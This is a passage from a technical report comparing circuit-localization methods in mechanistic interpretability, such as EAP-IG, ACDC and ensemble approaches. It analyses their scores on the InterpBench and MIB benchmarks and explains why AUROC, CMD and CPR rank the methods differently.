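Tan and colleagues treat the ten-size version as their main result because it compares every method at the same sizes, while the finer version has at most 16 points for ACDC and SP and many more for the other methods. That is a reasonable concern about the results for ACDC and SP. But for methods that rank every edge, the finer version is much closer to what AUROC is supposed to measure, and on that version EAP-IG has a solid lead over GCL and PGExplainer.

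ACDC and EAP-IG are also hard to separate in the finer version, as Gupta and colleagues found, with medians only 0.004 apart. The other methods rank differently. EAP was last by a wide margin in the original test but is third here by median, well above edge SP, which had been close behind the leaders. EAP's mean is much lower than its median, which suggests that it works well on most of these models and fails badly on a few. The 16 models in the original test may have included a larger share of the kind on which it fails.

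### How many of the selected edges are true

Despite the high scores in the table above, the methods are not close to solving these small networks. Tan and colleagues also limited each method to circuits with no more edges than the planted one and measured precision and recall. Average precision, in the last column, summarizes precision over a range of circuit sizes and, unlike AUROC, falls sharply when many wrong edges rank near the top.

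| Method | Median precision | Median recall | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.581 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.487 |
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.615 |
| GCL | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.489 |
| PGExplainer | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.553 |
| Edge SP | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.509 |
| Node SP | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.352 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.379 |

GCL's median AUROC is about 0.95 in both evaluations, yet its median precision is 0.534. As noted earlier, the two can diverge when few edges are true, and here the median is 5.7%. In a graph of 262 edges, that is 15 true edges and 247 others. Suppose a method's ranking begins as follows:

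| Position in the ranking | Edges |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | 7 wrong |
| 8–15 | 8 true |
| 16–28 | 13 wrong |
| 29–35 | 7 true |
| 36–262 | 227 wrong |

The true circuit has 15 edges. Eight of the 15 top-ranked edges belong to it, so a circuit of the right size has a precision of 0.53. But those eight edges each outrank 240 of the 247 wrong edges, and the other seven true edges each outrank 227, so the AUROC is (8 × 240 + 7 × 227)/(15 × 247), or 0.947.

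A precision of 0.53 is about nine times what guessing would achieve. But nearly half the edges are spurious and about as many true ones are missing, which is a problem for anyone trying to read an algorithm off the circuit.

The table also shows differences between methods with similar AUROCs. With ten sizes, GCL's median AUROC was slightly higher than those of ACDC and EAP, but both find more of the circuit when limited to its size. Removing message passing from GCL lowered the AUROC by only 0.020, but it lowered precision from 0.534 to 0.381 and recall from 0.462 to 0.300. The drops in precision and recall are better evidence that message passing helps than the drop in AUROC.

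ACDC has the highest precision but not the highest recall. Unlike a ranking method, it cannot add its next-best edges until the circuit reaches the size limit, so it may return fewer edges than the limit allows. EAP-IG has the highest average precision. EAP has the highest recall at the planted circuit's size, but its average precision is much lower than EAP-IG's, which is again consistent with EAP failing badly on a few models.

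No method has a median recall above 0.6 at the planted circuit's own size. Some of the missing edges may not belong in the answer key, because a planted program can contain steps that do not affect the output. Allowing larger circuits recovers the missing edges but lowers precision. At MIB's 10% size, EAP-IG has a median recall of 1 but a median precision of 0.289, so more than two thirds of the edges in a typical circuit are not in the planted one.

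## How methods ranked on language models

On the ordinary language models in MIB, EAP-IG-inputs had the best average score of the methods that could run in every case. Its lead over plain EAP is large on CPR, which measures how well a circuit performs the task, and very small on CMD, which measures how closely a circuit's behavior matches the full model's. Entries in a 2025 competition later raised the best CPR scores on three combinations of model and task but did not clearly improve CMD.

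### The baselines

Mueller and colleagues ran the baselines themselves on the public test sets. The table shows CMD scores, where 0 is best. It covers EAP with three kinds of replacement value and the two versions of EAP-IG, which both use counterfactual values. "Learned" refers to the optimized replacement vectors. The arithmetic row averages addition and subtraction, and a dash marks a missing score.

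| Task and model | Random | EAP, mean | EAP, learned | EAP, counterfactual | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.25 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.04 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.07 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
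| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.16 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.22 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.28 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

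EAP-IG-inputs has the lowest average CMD score over the 11 rows, 0.068. Plain EAP with counterfactual values averages 0.075, EAP-IG-activations 0.095 and random circuits 0.72. Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients improve on plain attribution patching, but the CMD scores support that only weakly. Plain EAP matches or beats EAP-IG-inputs on seven of the 11 rows, and EAP-IG-inputs has the better average only because of one row, IOI in Qwen-2.5. Without that row, plain EAP would average 0.068 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.073.

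Small circuits have little effect on CMD. A method whose circuits did nothing at sizes up to 2% of the edges (about 650 in GPT-2 Small) and were perfect from 5% up would still score 0.034.

The methods differ much more in their CPR scores, where higher is better. The next table adds node attribution patching (NAP), which scores single neurons rather than edges, and a variant that uses integrated gradients (NAP-IG).

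| Task and model | EAP, mean | EAP, counterfactual | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | NAP | NAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.29 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 | 0.30 | 1.52 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
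| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.33 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.71 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.69 | 1.87 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.26 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.01 | 1.53 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

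Here EAP-IG-inputs beats plain EAP on every row, averaging 1.56 compared with 0.93. EAP-IG-activations averages 1.30. It does about as well as EAP-IG-inputs on most rows, but much worse on both metrics for the two ARC tasks in Llama-3.1. Those tasks are science questions in the largest model, and every method does worse on them than on IOI. On ARC Challenge, plain EAP has the best CMD in the first table, at 0.18.

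Counterfactual replacement values beat the alternatives on CMD almost by construction. EAP has a worse CMD with mean values than with counterfactual values on all 11 rows, and it is also worse with learned values on all three rows that have a score. Arad and colleagues note that every evaluation in these tables used counterfactual ablation. A method that scores edges by their counterfactual effect therefore estimates exactly what the test measures, while the other two estimate something slightly different. On the planted IOI model, where the test compares edges with an answer key, mean and learned values did slightly better than counterfactual ones. The CMD results are therefore useful for choosing a replacement value that gets a high MIB score, but they are weaker evidence about which value best reveals a mechanism.

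NAP does badly. On seven of the 11 rows its CPR is between 0.26 and 0.30, barely above the 0.25 a method would get if its circuits did nothing until they included the whole model. This is partly because MIB counts all of a neuron's outgoing edges when the neuron is included, which uses up the size limit quickly. Adding integrated gradients (NAP-IG) raises the average CPR from 0.59 to 0.89. On multiple choice, however, NAP-IG has the highest CPR in the table for both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, with 1.87 against 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs in Llama-3.1. This result calls for caution because there are only 50 test questions, but plain NAP shows the same jump. Perhaps the neurons that carry the answer letter send it along many useful edges, which would suit a method that includes all of a neuron's edges together.

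Information flow routes (IFR), which uses neither a counterfactual nor a gradient, is also weak on language models. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues at LMU Munich considered it for the 2025 competition and dropped it. In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (2025), they rescaled the other methods' scores so that the edges entering each component summed to 1, as they do in IFR, and built circuits with greedy search, but the results were clearly worse than those of EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues report that uniform gradient sampling, which learns a mask over edges, performed well where they could run it.

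### Exact patching and the choice of metric

Exact edge patching measures what EAP and EAP-IG estimate, but it does not always outperform them. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, its CMD of 0.02 and CPR of 2.30 are the best scores for that task and model in the two tables above. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its CMD is 0.49, which is closer to random's score than to a perfect 0.

That second result is also the plainest case of the two metrics disagreeing about which method is better:

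| Method, IOI in Qwen-2.5 | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.49 | 1.21 |

Plain EAP scores far better than exact patching by CMD, but by CPR it finds almost nothing, while exact patching finds a circuit that outperforms the model. This is probably because MIB ranks edges by absolute score for CMD and by signed score for CPR. EAP's largest absolute scores evidently include many of the edges that matter, but its largest positive scores do not produce a working circuit, so it seems to estimate the size of an edge's effect better than its direction here. Exact patching measures the direction of each edge's effect, and its positive edges do form a working circuit. When the ranking ignores sign, its circuits also include edges that hurt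 the answer, and they stop resembling the full model. Exact patching's smaller sample of examples may also explain some of its poor CMD result.

Exact patching has scores for only three of the 11 combinations, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 Small or Qwen-2.5 is the typical case. Exact patching took too long to run on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and limits of time or memory also ruled out learned replacement values and uniform gradient sampling on the larger models. The averages over all 11 rows therefore compare only the methods that could run on an 8-billion-parameter model. The most compute-intensive methods were tested mainly on GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5, which are both small models.

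### Combining the scores of several methods

The 2025 BlackboxNLP competition invited others to beat these baselines. Three teams submitted a total of eight methods to the circuit-localization half of the benchmark, and a fourth team entered the other half, on locating causal variables. The organizers, Arad and colleagues, judged the submissions on the private test sets.

Mondorf and colleagues started from the idea that different methods may be biased towards different components, so that a combination might be more reliable than any one of them. Their parallel ensemble computes three scores for each edge, with EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations, and averages them. They assume the three are comparable because each is an estimate of the same quantity, the effect of patching the edge exactly. They also tried a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum, and found that the plain mean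 worked best. Two invented edges show how the choice can matter:

| Edge | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

EAP scores P too low, perhaps because the gradient is flat there, and scores Q too high. The maximum keeps Q's inflated score and the minimum keeps P's low score, so both rank Q first, while the mean ranks P first.

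The sequential ensemble instead uses a cheap method to give an expensive one a good start. The expensive method is edge pruning, which learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for every edge, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Score every edge with EAP-IG-inputs and drop the signs.
2. Within each layer, replace the scores by ranks running from 0 to 1.
3. Convert the ranks into probabilities of keeping each edge, using an S-shaped curve whose average matches a chosen starting sparsity.
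4. Convert those probabilities into the parameters that edge pruning trains, and train them for 1,000 steps.
5. Give each learned mask value a sign, because a mask shows how much an edge matters but not whether it helps.

With a starting sparsity of 90%, the average probability is 10%. Five edges in one layer, from strongest to weakest, might then start at 0.33, 0.12, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.003. Because step 2 works within layers, the strongest edge in a layer that hardly matters starts at the same probability as the strongest edge in a crucial layer, and training has to correct this.

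Edge pruning computes the mask from a trained parameter, log α. It adds random noise to log α, squeezes the result between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, stretches that to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. With the noise at its middle value, a log α of −3 gives a mask of exactly 0, a log α of 0 gives 0.5, and a log α of 3 gives exactly 1. The stretching lets the method switch an edge completely off or on, which a sigmoid alone never does.

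For the signs in step 5, Mondorf and colleagues tried using either the sign EAP-IG originally gave the edge or the gradient of a metric with respect to the trained mask. The gradient indicates whether letting more of the edge through would help. They searched over settings and chose the gradient for GPT-2 Small and the original EAP-IG signs for both tasks in Qwen-2.5.

That search chose the settings that minimized CMD − CPR on the validation data, which in practice meant tuning for CPR. For GPT-2 Small on IOI, the baseline's CMD on the public test set was already 0.03, so even a perfect CMD could improve this objective by only 0.03. The sequential ensemble raised CPR on the same test set from 1.85 to 2.22, an improvement of 0.37.

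Finally, a hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores, the three from attribution and the signed ones from edge pruning. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, its rounded results are the same as the parallel ensemble's on both metrics and both test sets. Adding edge pruning seems to have made almost no difference there, possibly because mask values and estimated changes in the logits are on different scales and the attribution scores dominated the average.

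### Choosing edges more carefully

Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scoring but changed the method for turning scores into a circuit. Arad and colleagues describe the entry as having three parts.

In the first part, bootstrapping, the team resampled the training data, scored the edges on each resample, and filtered out edges whose scores had an unstable sign across resamples. Suppose one edge scores 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on five resamples and another scores 0.5, −0.2, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.4. Their averages are almost equal, 0.26 and 0.24, so an ordinary ranking would treat them alike, but bootstrapping keeps the first and drops the second because its sign changes.

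The second part reserves a fixed proportion of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute value. Take six edges whose effects simply add up, with scores of 0.9, −0.8, −0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so that the full model scores 0.9. A circuit may include four of them:

| Selection rule | Edges chosen | Circuit's score | Distance from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
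| Absolute value | 0.9, −0.8, −0.7, 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Signed value | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Three quarters reserved for positive edges | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The mixed rule comes closest to the model if the proportion is well chosen. In the team's validation tests, it helped on GPT-2 Small but hurt on three other combinations.

The third part replaces greedy construction with integer linear programming, which assigns each edge a 0 or 1 and finds the assignment with the highest total score that satisfies constraints such as a limit on the number of edges. Greedy search cannot undo a choice. Suppose the edges are A → output (0.5), input → A (0.1), B → output (0.4) and input → B (0.9), and the limit is two. Starting from the output, greedy search takes A → output and then B → output, which total 0.9 but don't connect to the input. An integer linear program that requires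 a complete path takes input → B and B → output, which total 1.3.

Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping inconsistent edges and mixing the two rankings may act as a kind of regularization, keeping the circuit's behaviour closer to the whole model's. That would fit the entry's strong results on CMD, but the final scores don't show which of the entry's three parts produced them.

### Scoring whole paths

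Brunello and colleagues entered a method called Isolating Path Effects (IPE), which scores complete paths from the input embeddings to the output logits instead of single edges. An edge usually belongs to many paths, so patching it mixes their effects. Suppose component A adds its inputs x and y and sends the sum to both B and C. B doubles the sum, C triples it, and the output is B + C. On the original input, x and y are both 1, so A is 2 and the output is 4 + 6 = 10. On the counterfactual input, x and y are both 0.

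| Intervention | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the edge from y to A | 5 | 5 |
| Patch the edge from A to B | 6 | 4 |
| Replace only the path from y through A and B to the output | 8 | 2 |

The first intervention also changes what reaches C, and the second also removes what x sent to B. To isolate the path, the experimenter computes what A would have sent if only y had its counterfactual value, and passes the result only to B. IPE can also delete a path's effect instead of replacing it.

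The drawback is the number of paths. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, a path at a single token position can go through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP block or around it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through the 12 layers. No method could score every path, so the quality of the result depends on which paths a search visits.

### Scores on the private test

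The three teams can be compared only on the three combinations of model and task that all of them had to cover. Every score below comes from the private test sets. The EAP-IG-inputs row is the baseline that Mondorf and colleagues list for those sets. "Edge selection" is the full entry by Nikankin and colleagues.

| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 Small | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 Small | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
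|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| IPE | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

IPE's last CMD score may be misplaced. Arad and colleagues list it under arithmetic in Llama-3.1, but they list the matching CPR score under multiple choice in Qwen-2.5. Multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 was one of the required combinations, so both scores probably belong there.

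The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR in every column, though the parallel ensemble ties it in one. Its average is 1.83, compared with 1.59 for the baseline, and about three quarters of that gain comes from GPT-2 Small. The sequential ensemble averages 1.75. The parallel ensemble averages 1.59, the same as the baseline, because its losses on multiple choice cancel its gains on IOI. Mondorf and colleagues describe the parallel ensemble's improvements as consistent, but these results don't support that.

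On CMD, no method clearly beat the baseline, EAP-IG-inputs. Mondorf and colleagues report an average of 0.03 for both the baseline and the hybrid ensemble and call the hybrid's score the lowest, but before rounding the baseline is better, at 0.027 against 0.030. The baseline's scores may be mislabeled, however. They are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05, which are much closer to the public scores of EAP-IG-activations (0.03, 0.01 and 0.05) than to those of EAP-IG-inputs (0.03, 0.02 and 0.08). If they belong to EAP-IG-activations, the hybrid may well have improved on EAP-IG-inputs, by a few hundredths at most.

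IPE did well on GPT-2 Small but failed on Qwen-2.5, where its CPR scores are not far above those of circuits that do nothing. Arad and colleagues write that all submissions were better than or comparable to the strongest baselines, which is true of IPE only on GPT-2 Small. Their conclusions that there was no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric are better supported.

Only Nikankin and colleagues covered many more than the required combinations, nine in all. Their private CPR is higher than the public score of EAP-IG-inputs on seven of the nine, usually by 0.1 or less, and lower on two. Their CMD is better on three, equal on three and worse on three. Arad and colleagues call these CMD scores especially strong, and most are very low. The one large failure is on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where the entry has a CMD of 0.45 and EAP-IG-inputs has 0.14.

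The teams left many other cells empty. Arad and colleagues warn that a team may have lacked graphics cards before the deadline, so an empty cell doesn't show that a method needs too much compute. They also did not compare running times. The hybrid ensemble needs three attribution runs, a training run and a search over settings to improve on one of those attribution runs, so a comparison at equal compute could give different results.

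### Public and private scores compared

The comparison over nine combinations mixes baseline scores from the public test set with submission scores from the private one, which would mislead if the two sets gave different results. Arad and colleagues also mix them in their tables, where they state in the captions that all scores come from the private test set but repeat Mueller and colleagues' public scores in the baseline rows.

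Public and private test scores agree quite well for circuits that have both. EAP-IG-inputs has a public CPR of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16 on the three required combinations, close to its private 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15. The ensembles' scores differ more, by up to 0.2, but on IOI the four methods rank in the same order on both test sets, in both models. Results are less stable on multiple choice, where the parallel and sequential ensembles tie at 0.99 on the 50 public questions but score 0.79 and 1.16 on the 50 private ones.

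Differences in scores between research groups are a bigger concern. Mondorf and colleagues warn that they could not exactly reproduce the official baselines on the public data. The discrepancy is larger for IOI in Gemma-2, where Nikankin and colleagues report a public CPR of 5.62 for their EAP-IG baseline and Mueller and colleagues report 3.20 for EAP-IG-inputs. Nikankin and colleagues' own method drops by about as much between the public test, where it scores 5.45, and the private one, where it scores 3.01. So the drop probably has little to do with the private sentences. More likely, something in the team's runs, such as the choice of examples or the way it built the circuits, produced higher scores than the organizers' procedure does. A new method should therefore be compared with a baseline from the same group's code.

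### Reading circuits from the answer tokens

Researchers have also used MIB's data and metrics outside the competition. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither gradients nor patching. The researchers hypothesize that a token such as "Paris", run through the model by itself, passes through the same components that would produce "Paris" as an answer, and so reveals the directions those components write in.

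The method first runs the right and the wrong answer through the model separately and subtracts one final-layer vector from the other. This difference, scaled to length 1, is the answer direction. The method then runs the original and counterfactual prompts and records how much each component's output changes. A component's direct score is the part of that change that lies along the answer direction. If the two answer vectors differ by (3, 4), dividing by the length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A head whose output changes by (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A head whose output changes by (4, −3) scores 0, although its change is larger, because that change favors neither answer.

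The method scores edges by working back from the last layer. For each head, it computes the share of the signal in the query, key and value inputs that came from each earlier component. As in information flow routes, the shares for each input add up to 1. But here they count only what changes between the two prompts, so a component that writes the same vector for both gets a share of zero.

The method weights the three inputs by their Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. It computes the head's score for all eight combinations of original and counterfactual inputs and averages how much each input adds over every order in which one could restore them. For the query this comes to

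φ_Q = ⅓ (S_Q − S_∅) + ⅙ (S_QK − S_K) + ⅙ (S_QV − S_V) + ⅓ (S_QKV − S_KV)

where S_QK, for example, is the head's score when the query and key are original and the value is counterfactual. If a head scores 6 when both its query and its value are original and 0 otherwise, the query gets ⅙ × 6 + ⅓ × 6 = 3, the value gets 3 and the key gets nothing.

Saurez and colleagues used MIB's prompts to test the method on IOI and multiple choice. They also tested it on subject-verb agreement, which is not in MIB. Two of their four models are in MIB. They ran all the methods themselves, including the baselines. Each cell lists the CMD for Circuit Fingerprints, plain EAP and EAP-IG-inputs, in that order.

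| Model | IOI | Subject-verb agreement | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 | – |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.04, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.05 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 0.01, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.05, 0.04 |

EAP-IG-inputs beats Circuit Fingerprints in all 11 cells. Circuit Fingerprints beats plain EAP in one cell, ties with it in three and loses in seven. The average scores, where lower is better, are 0.061 for Circuit Fingerprints, 0.046 for plain EAP and 0.030 for EAP-IG-inputs. Saurez and colleagues say they wanted only to show that the geometry of the answer tokens contains the circuit, not to beat the gradient methods, and 0.061 is a respectable score for a method that never measures or estimates the effect of an intervention.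 Circuit Fingerprints also ignores layer normalization and everything that happens before the last token. This second omission probably hurts its score on IOI, where some heads in the hand-found circuit act earlier in the sentence, at the repeated name.

They also tested the directions causally on 100 IOI prompts. Pushing the model's activations along the directions taken from the answer tokens lowered the average logit difference between the right and wrong names to −4.07, compared with −7.34 for ordinary activation patching. The directions therefore control the answer, but less strongly than patching does.

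The CPR scores in the same study are not comparable with MIB's. For example, EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in GPT-2 Small has a CPR of 0.97 in the study and 1.85 in MIB. Nearly all the study's CPR scores are close to 1 − CMD, as expected when both metrics use the same circuits and faithfulness never rises much above 1. MIB's high CPR scores come from a separate series of circuits that leaves out the harmful edges. The study also reports a CPR of 1.50 with a CMD of 0.00, which is impossible for a single series of circuits and may be a misprint.

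### The leaderboard since the competition

mib-bench's leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, was running in August 2025, and its maintainers had just fixed a problem with ARC submissions. The private-test scores that Arad and colleagues published date from that year and do not cover later submissions.

CPR and CMD scores for newer methods have also appeared elsewhere. In June 2026, Wizwand's *circuit localization*, a page that collects benchmark results, listed a method called GIM on multiple choice and ARC Easy, and several variants of a method called DCD on IOI and on tasks outside MIB, such as sequence completion. Such a list is useful for finding methods but not for ranking them, because a method's score on a given task can depend on who builds the circuits. For example, EAP-IG-inputs has CPR scores of 0.97 and 1.85 on the same task with GPT-2 Small.

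## Why the rankings conflict

Plain EAP came last on the InterpBench models, but its average CMD on MIB's language models was almost as good as the best. Exact edge patching scored below random guessing on MIB's planted IOI model, but had the best CMD of any baseline on the same task in GPT-2 Small. Differences between the networks and between the metrics explain some of this. Part of it may be noise, because few methods have scores on both benchmarks. MIB has no scores for ACDC or subnetwork probing, and InterpBench has none for exact patching, information flow routes or uniform gradient sampling.

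### The two rankings side by side

The most direct comparison is within MIB, where Mueller and colleagues scored ten methods on their planted IOI model and on IOI in two language models. The table shows each method's rank by edge AUROC on the planted model and by CMD on the other two. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.

| Method | Planted model | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
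| EAP-IG-activations | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| EAP, mean | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| EAP, learned | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Information flow routes | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| NAP-IG | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| NAP | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Exact edge patching | 10 | 1 | 9 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Mueller and colleagues do not publish rank correlations, so the values below were calculated for this report from their rounded scores.

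| Rankings compared | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Planted model and GPT-2 Small | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Planted model and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Exact patching causes much of the disagreement between the rankings, since it ranks first on GPT-2 Small and near the bottom on both Qwen-2.5 and the planted model. When it is included, the correlation between methods' scores on the planted model and on GPT-2 Small is −0.03, and the Qwen-2.5 ranking is closer to the planted model's than to GPT-2 Small's. Without it, the rankings on the two language models agree closely with each other and less well with the planted model's, so some difference between the planted model and the language models remains.

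Little more can be concluded from these numbers. With ten methods, unrelated rankings will often produce correlations as large as 0.5 in either direction, and the ten are not fully independent, because three of them are EAP with different replacement values. Leaving out EAP with mean values, EAP with learned values, and exact patching raises the correlation with GPT-2 Small to 0.71, but choosing what to exclude after seeing the scores can inflate a correlation. The planted column also comes from a single small network, and another training run might order the methods differently.

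The comparison also changes the network and the metric at the same time. To separate their effects, we need to score the same networks with both metrics.

### Both metrics on the same networks

Tan and colleagues measured CMD and CPR, as well as edge AUROC, on their 16 held-out planted models. The table gives the averages.

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
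| ACDC | 0.043 | 0.956 |
| Edge SP | 0.047 | 0.952 |
| EAP-IG | 0.054 | 0.945 |
| PGExplainer | 0.105 | 0.894 |
| Node SP | 0.138 | 0.861 |
| EAP | 0.168 | 0.831 |
| GCL | 0.179 | 0.820 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.190 | 0.809 |

Both versions of subnetwork probing (SP) clearly beat Graph Circuit Learning (GCL) here. But Tan and colleagues describe GCL as comparable to edge SP and better than node SP on edge AUROC, and in their finer evaluation GCL has a median of 0.945, against 0.855 and 0.848 for the two versions of SP. Changing only the metric can therefore reverse a ranking.

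The rankings reverse partly because each method does better on the test that resembles its training. GCL learns from answer keys to recognize planted edges, which is what AUROC measures. Subnetwork probing learns a small mask that preserves the model's output, which is close to what CMD measures.

The two metrics also respond differently to missing edges. AUROC falls only a little if a method ranks one true edge too low, but a circuit may not work at all until its last edge is in place. This is the median share of planted edges that three of the methods recover at three circuit sizes:

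| Method | 5% of edges | 10% of edges | 20% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.929 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Edge SP | 0.745 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| GCL | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.975 |

If a method's circuits did nothing with up to 10% of the edges and worked perfectly with 20% or more, its CMD would be 0.149. If they did nothing with up to 5% and worked perfectly with 10% or more, it would be 0.074. We would expect GCL's score of 0.179 if a typical GCL circuit lacks something essential until it is fairly large. Wrong edges in a large circuit add little to CMD, because keeping an irrelevant edge doesn't change the output.

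Another reason, according to Tan and colleagues, is that a subgraph can preserve behaviour without containing the planted edges. The comparison between EAP-IG and edge SP gives this some support. EAP-IG recovers more of the planted circuit at 5% and 10%, yet edge SP has a slightly better CMD, which should not happen if the planted edges alone determined the behaviour. However, the CMD difference is only 0.007, and a few bad failures by EAP-IG could also produce it, because the CMD scores are means while the recall figures are medians.

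On these 16 networks, the rank correlation between median AUROC and average CMD is 0.43 for the six methods other than the two versions of GCL. We exclude GCL because its finer AUROC scores come from a different configuration. Six methods are too few for a precise estimate, but since the two metrics agree only moderately on the same networks, we shouldn't expect AUROC on one network to predict CMD on another.

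Mueller and colleagues included a planted model to measure completeness, meaning whether a circuit contains everything that matters. They know of no practical way to compute this without a known circuit to compare against. One substitute is to ablate the circuit and see how far performance drops, but they point out that removing only part of a circuit can often ruin performance too. A good CMD score therefore doesn't show how much a circuit is missing, while AUROC penalizes every missing edge.

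CPR provides almost no information beyond CMD on these planted networks. For every method, the two add up to 0.999, the total width of MIB's circuit-size axis, so one determines the other. This happens when no circuit scores higher than the full model. The planted programs may have no components that work against the right answer, or the metrics used for these tasks may be unable to exceed the full model's score. Either way, these planted models cannot test whether a method can separate helpful components from harmful ones, which CPR does test in language models.

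### Small gradients

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the very small gradients in their trained networks may be why EAP and subnetwork probing did worse than ACDC, which doesn't use gradients.

Small gradients can explain a bad ranking only if the gradients are too small in some places and not in others. If every gradient were 1,000 times smaller, every EAP score would be 1,000 times smaller too, and the order of the edges would stay the same.

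The choice of metric could cause this. On tasks with categorical outputs, Gupta and colleagues ran EAP with cross-entropy. For a task with two possible answers, let D be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Then

loss = ln(1 + e^(−D))

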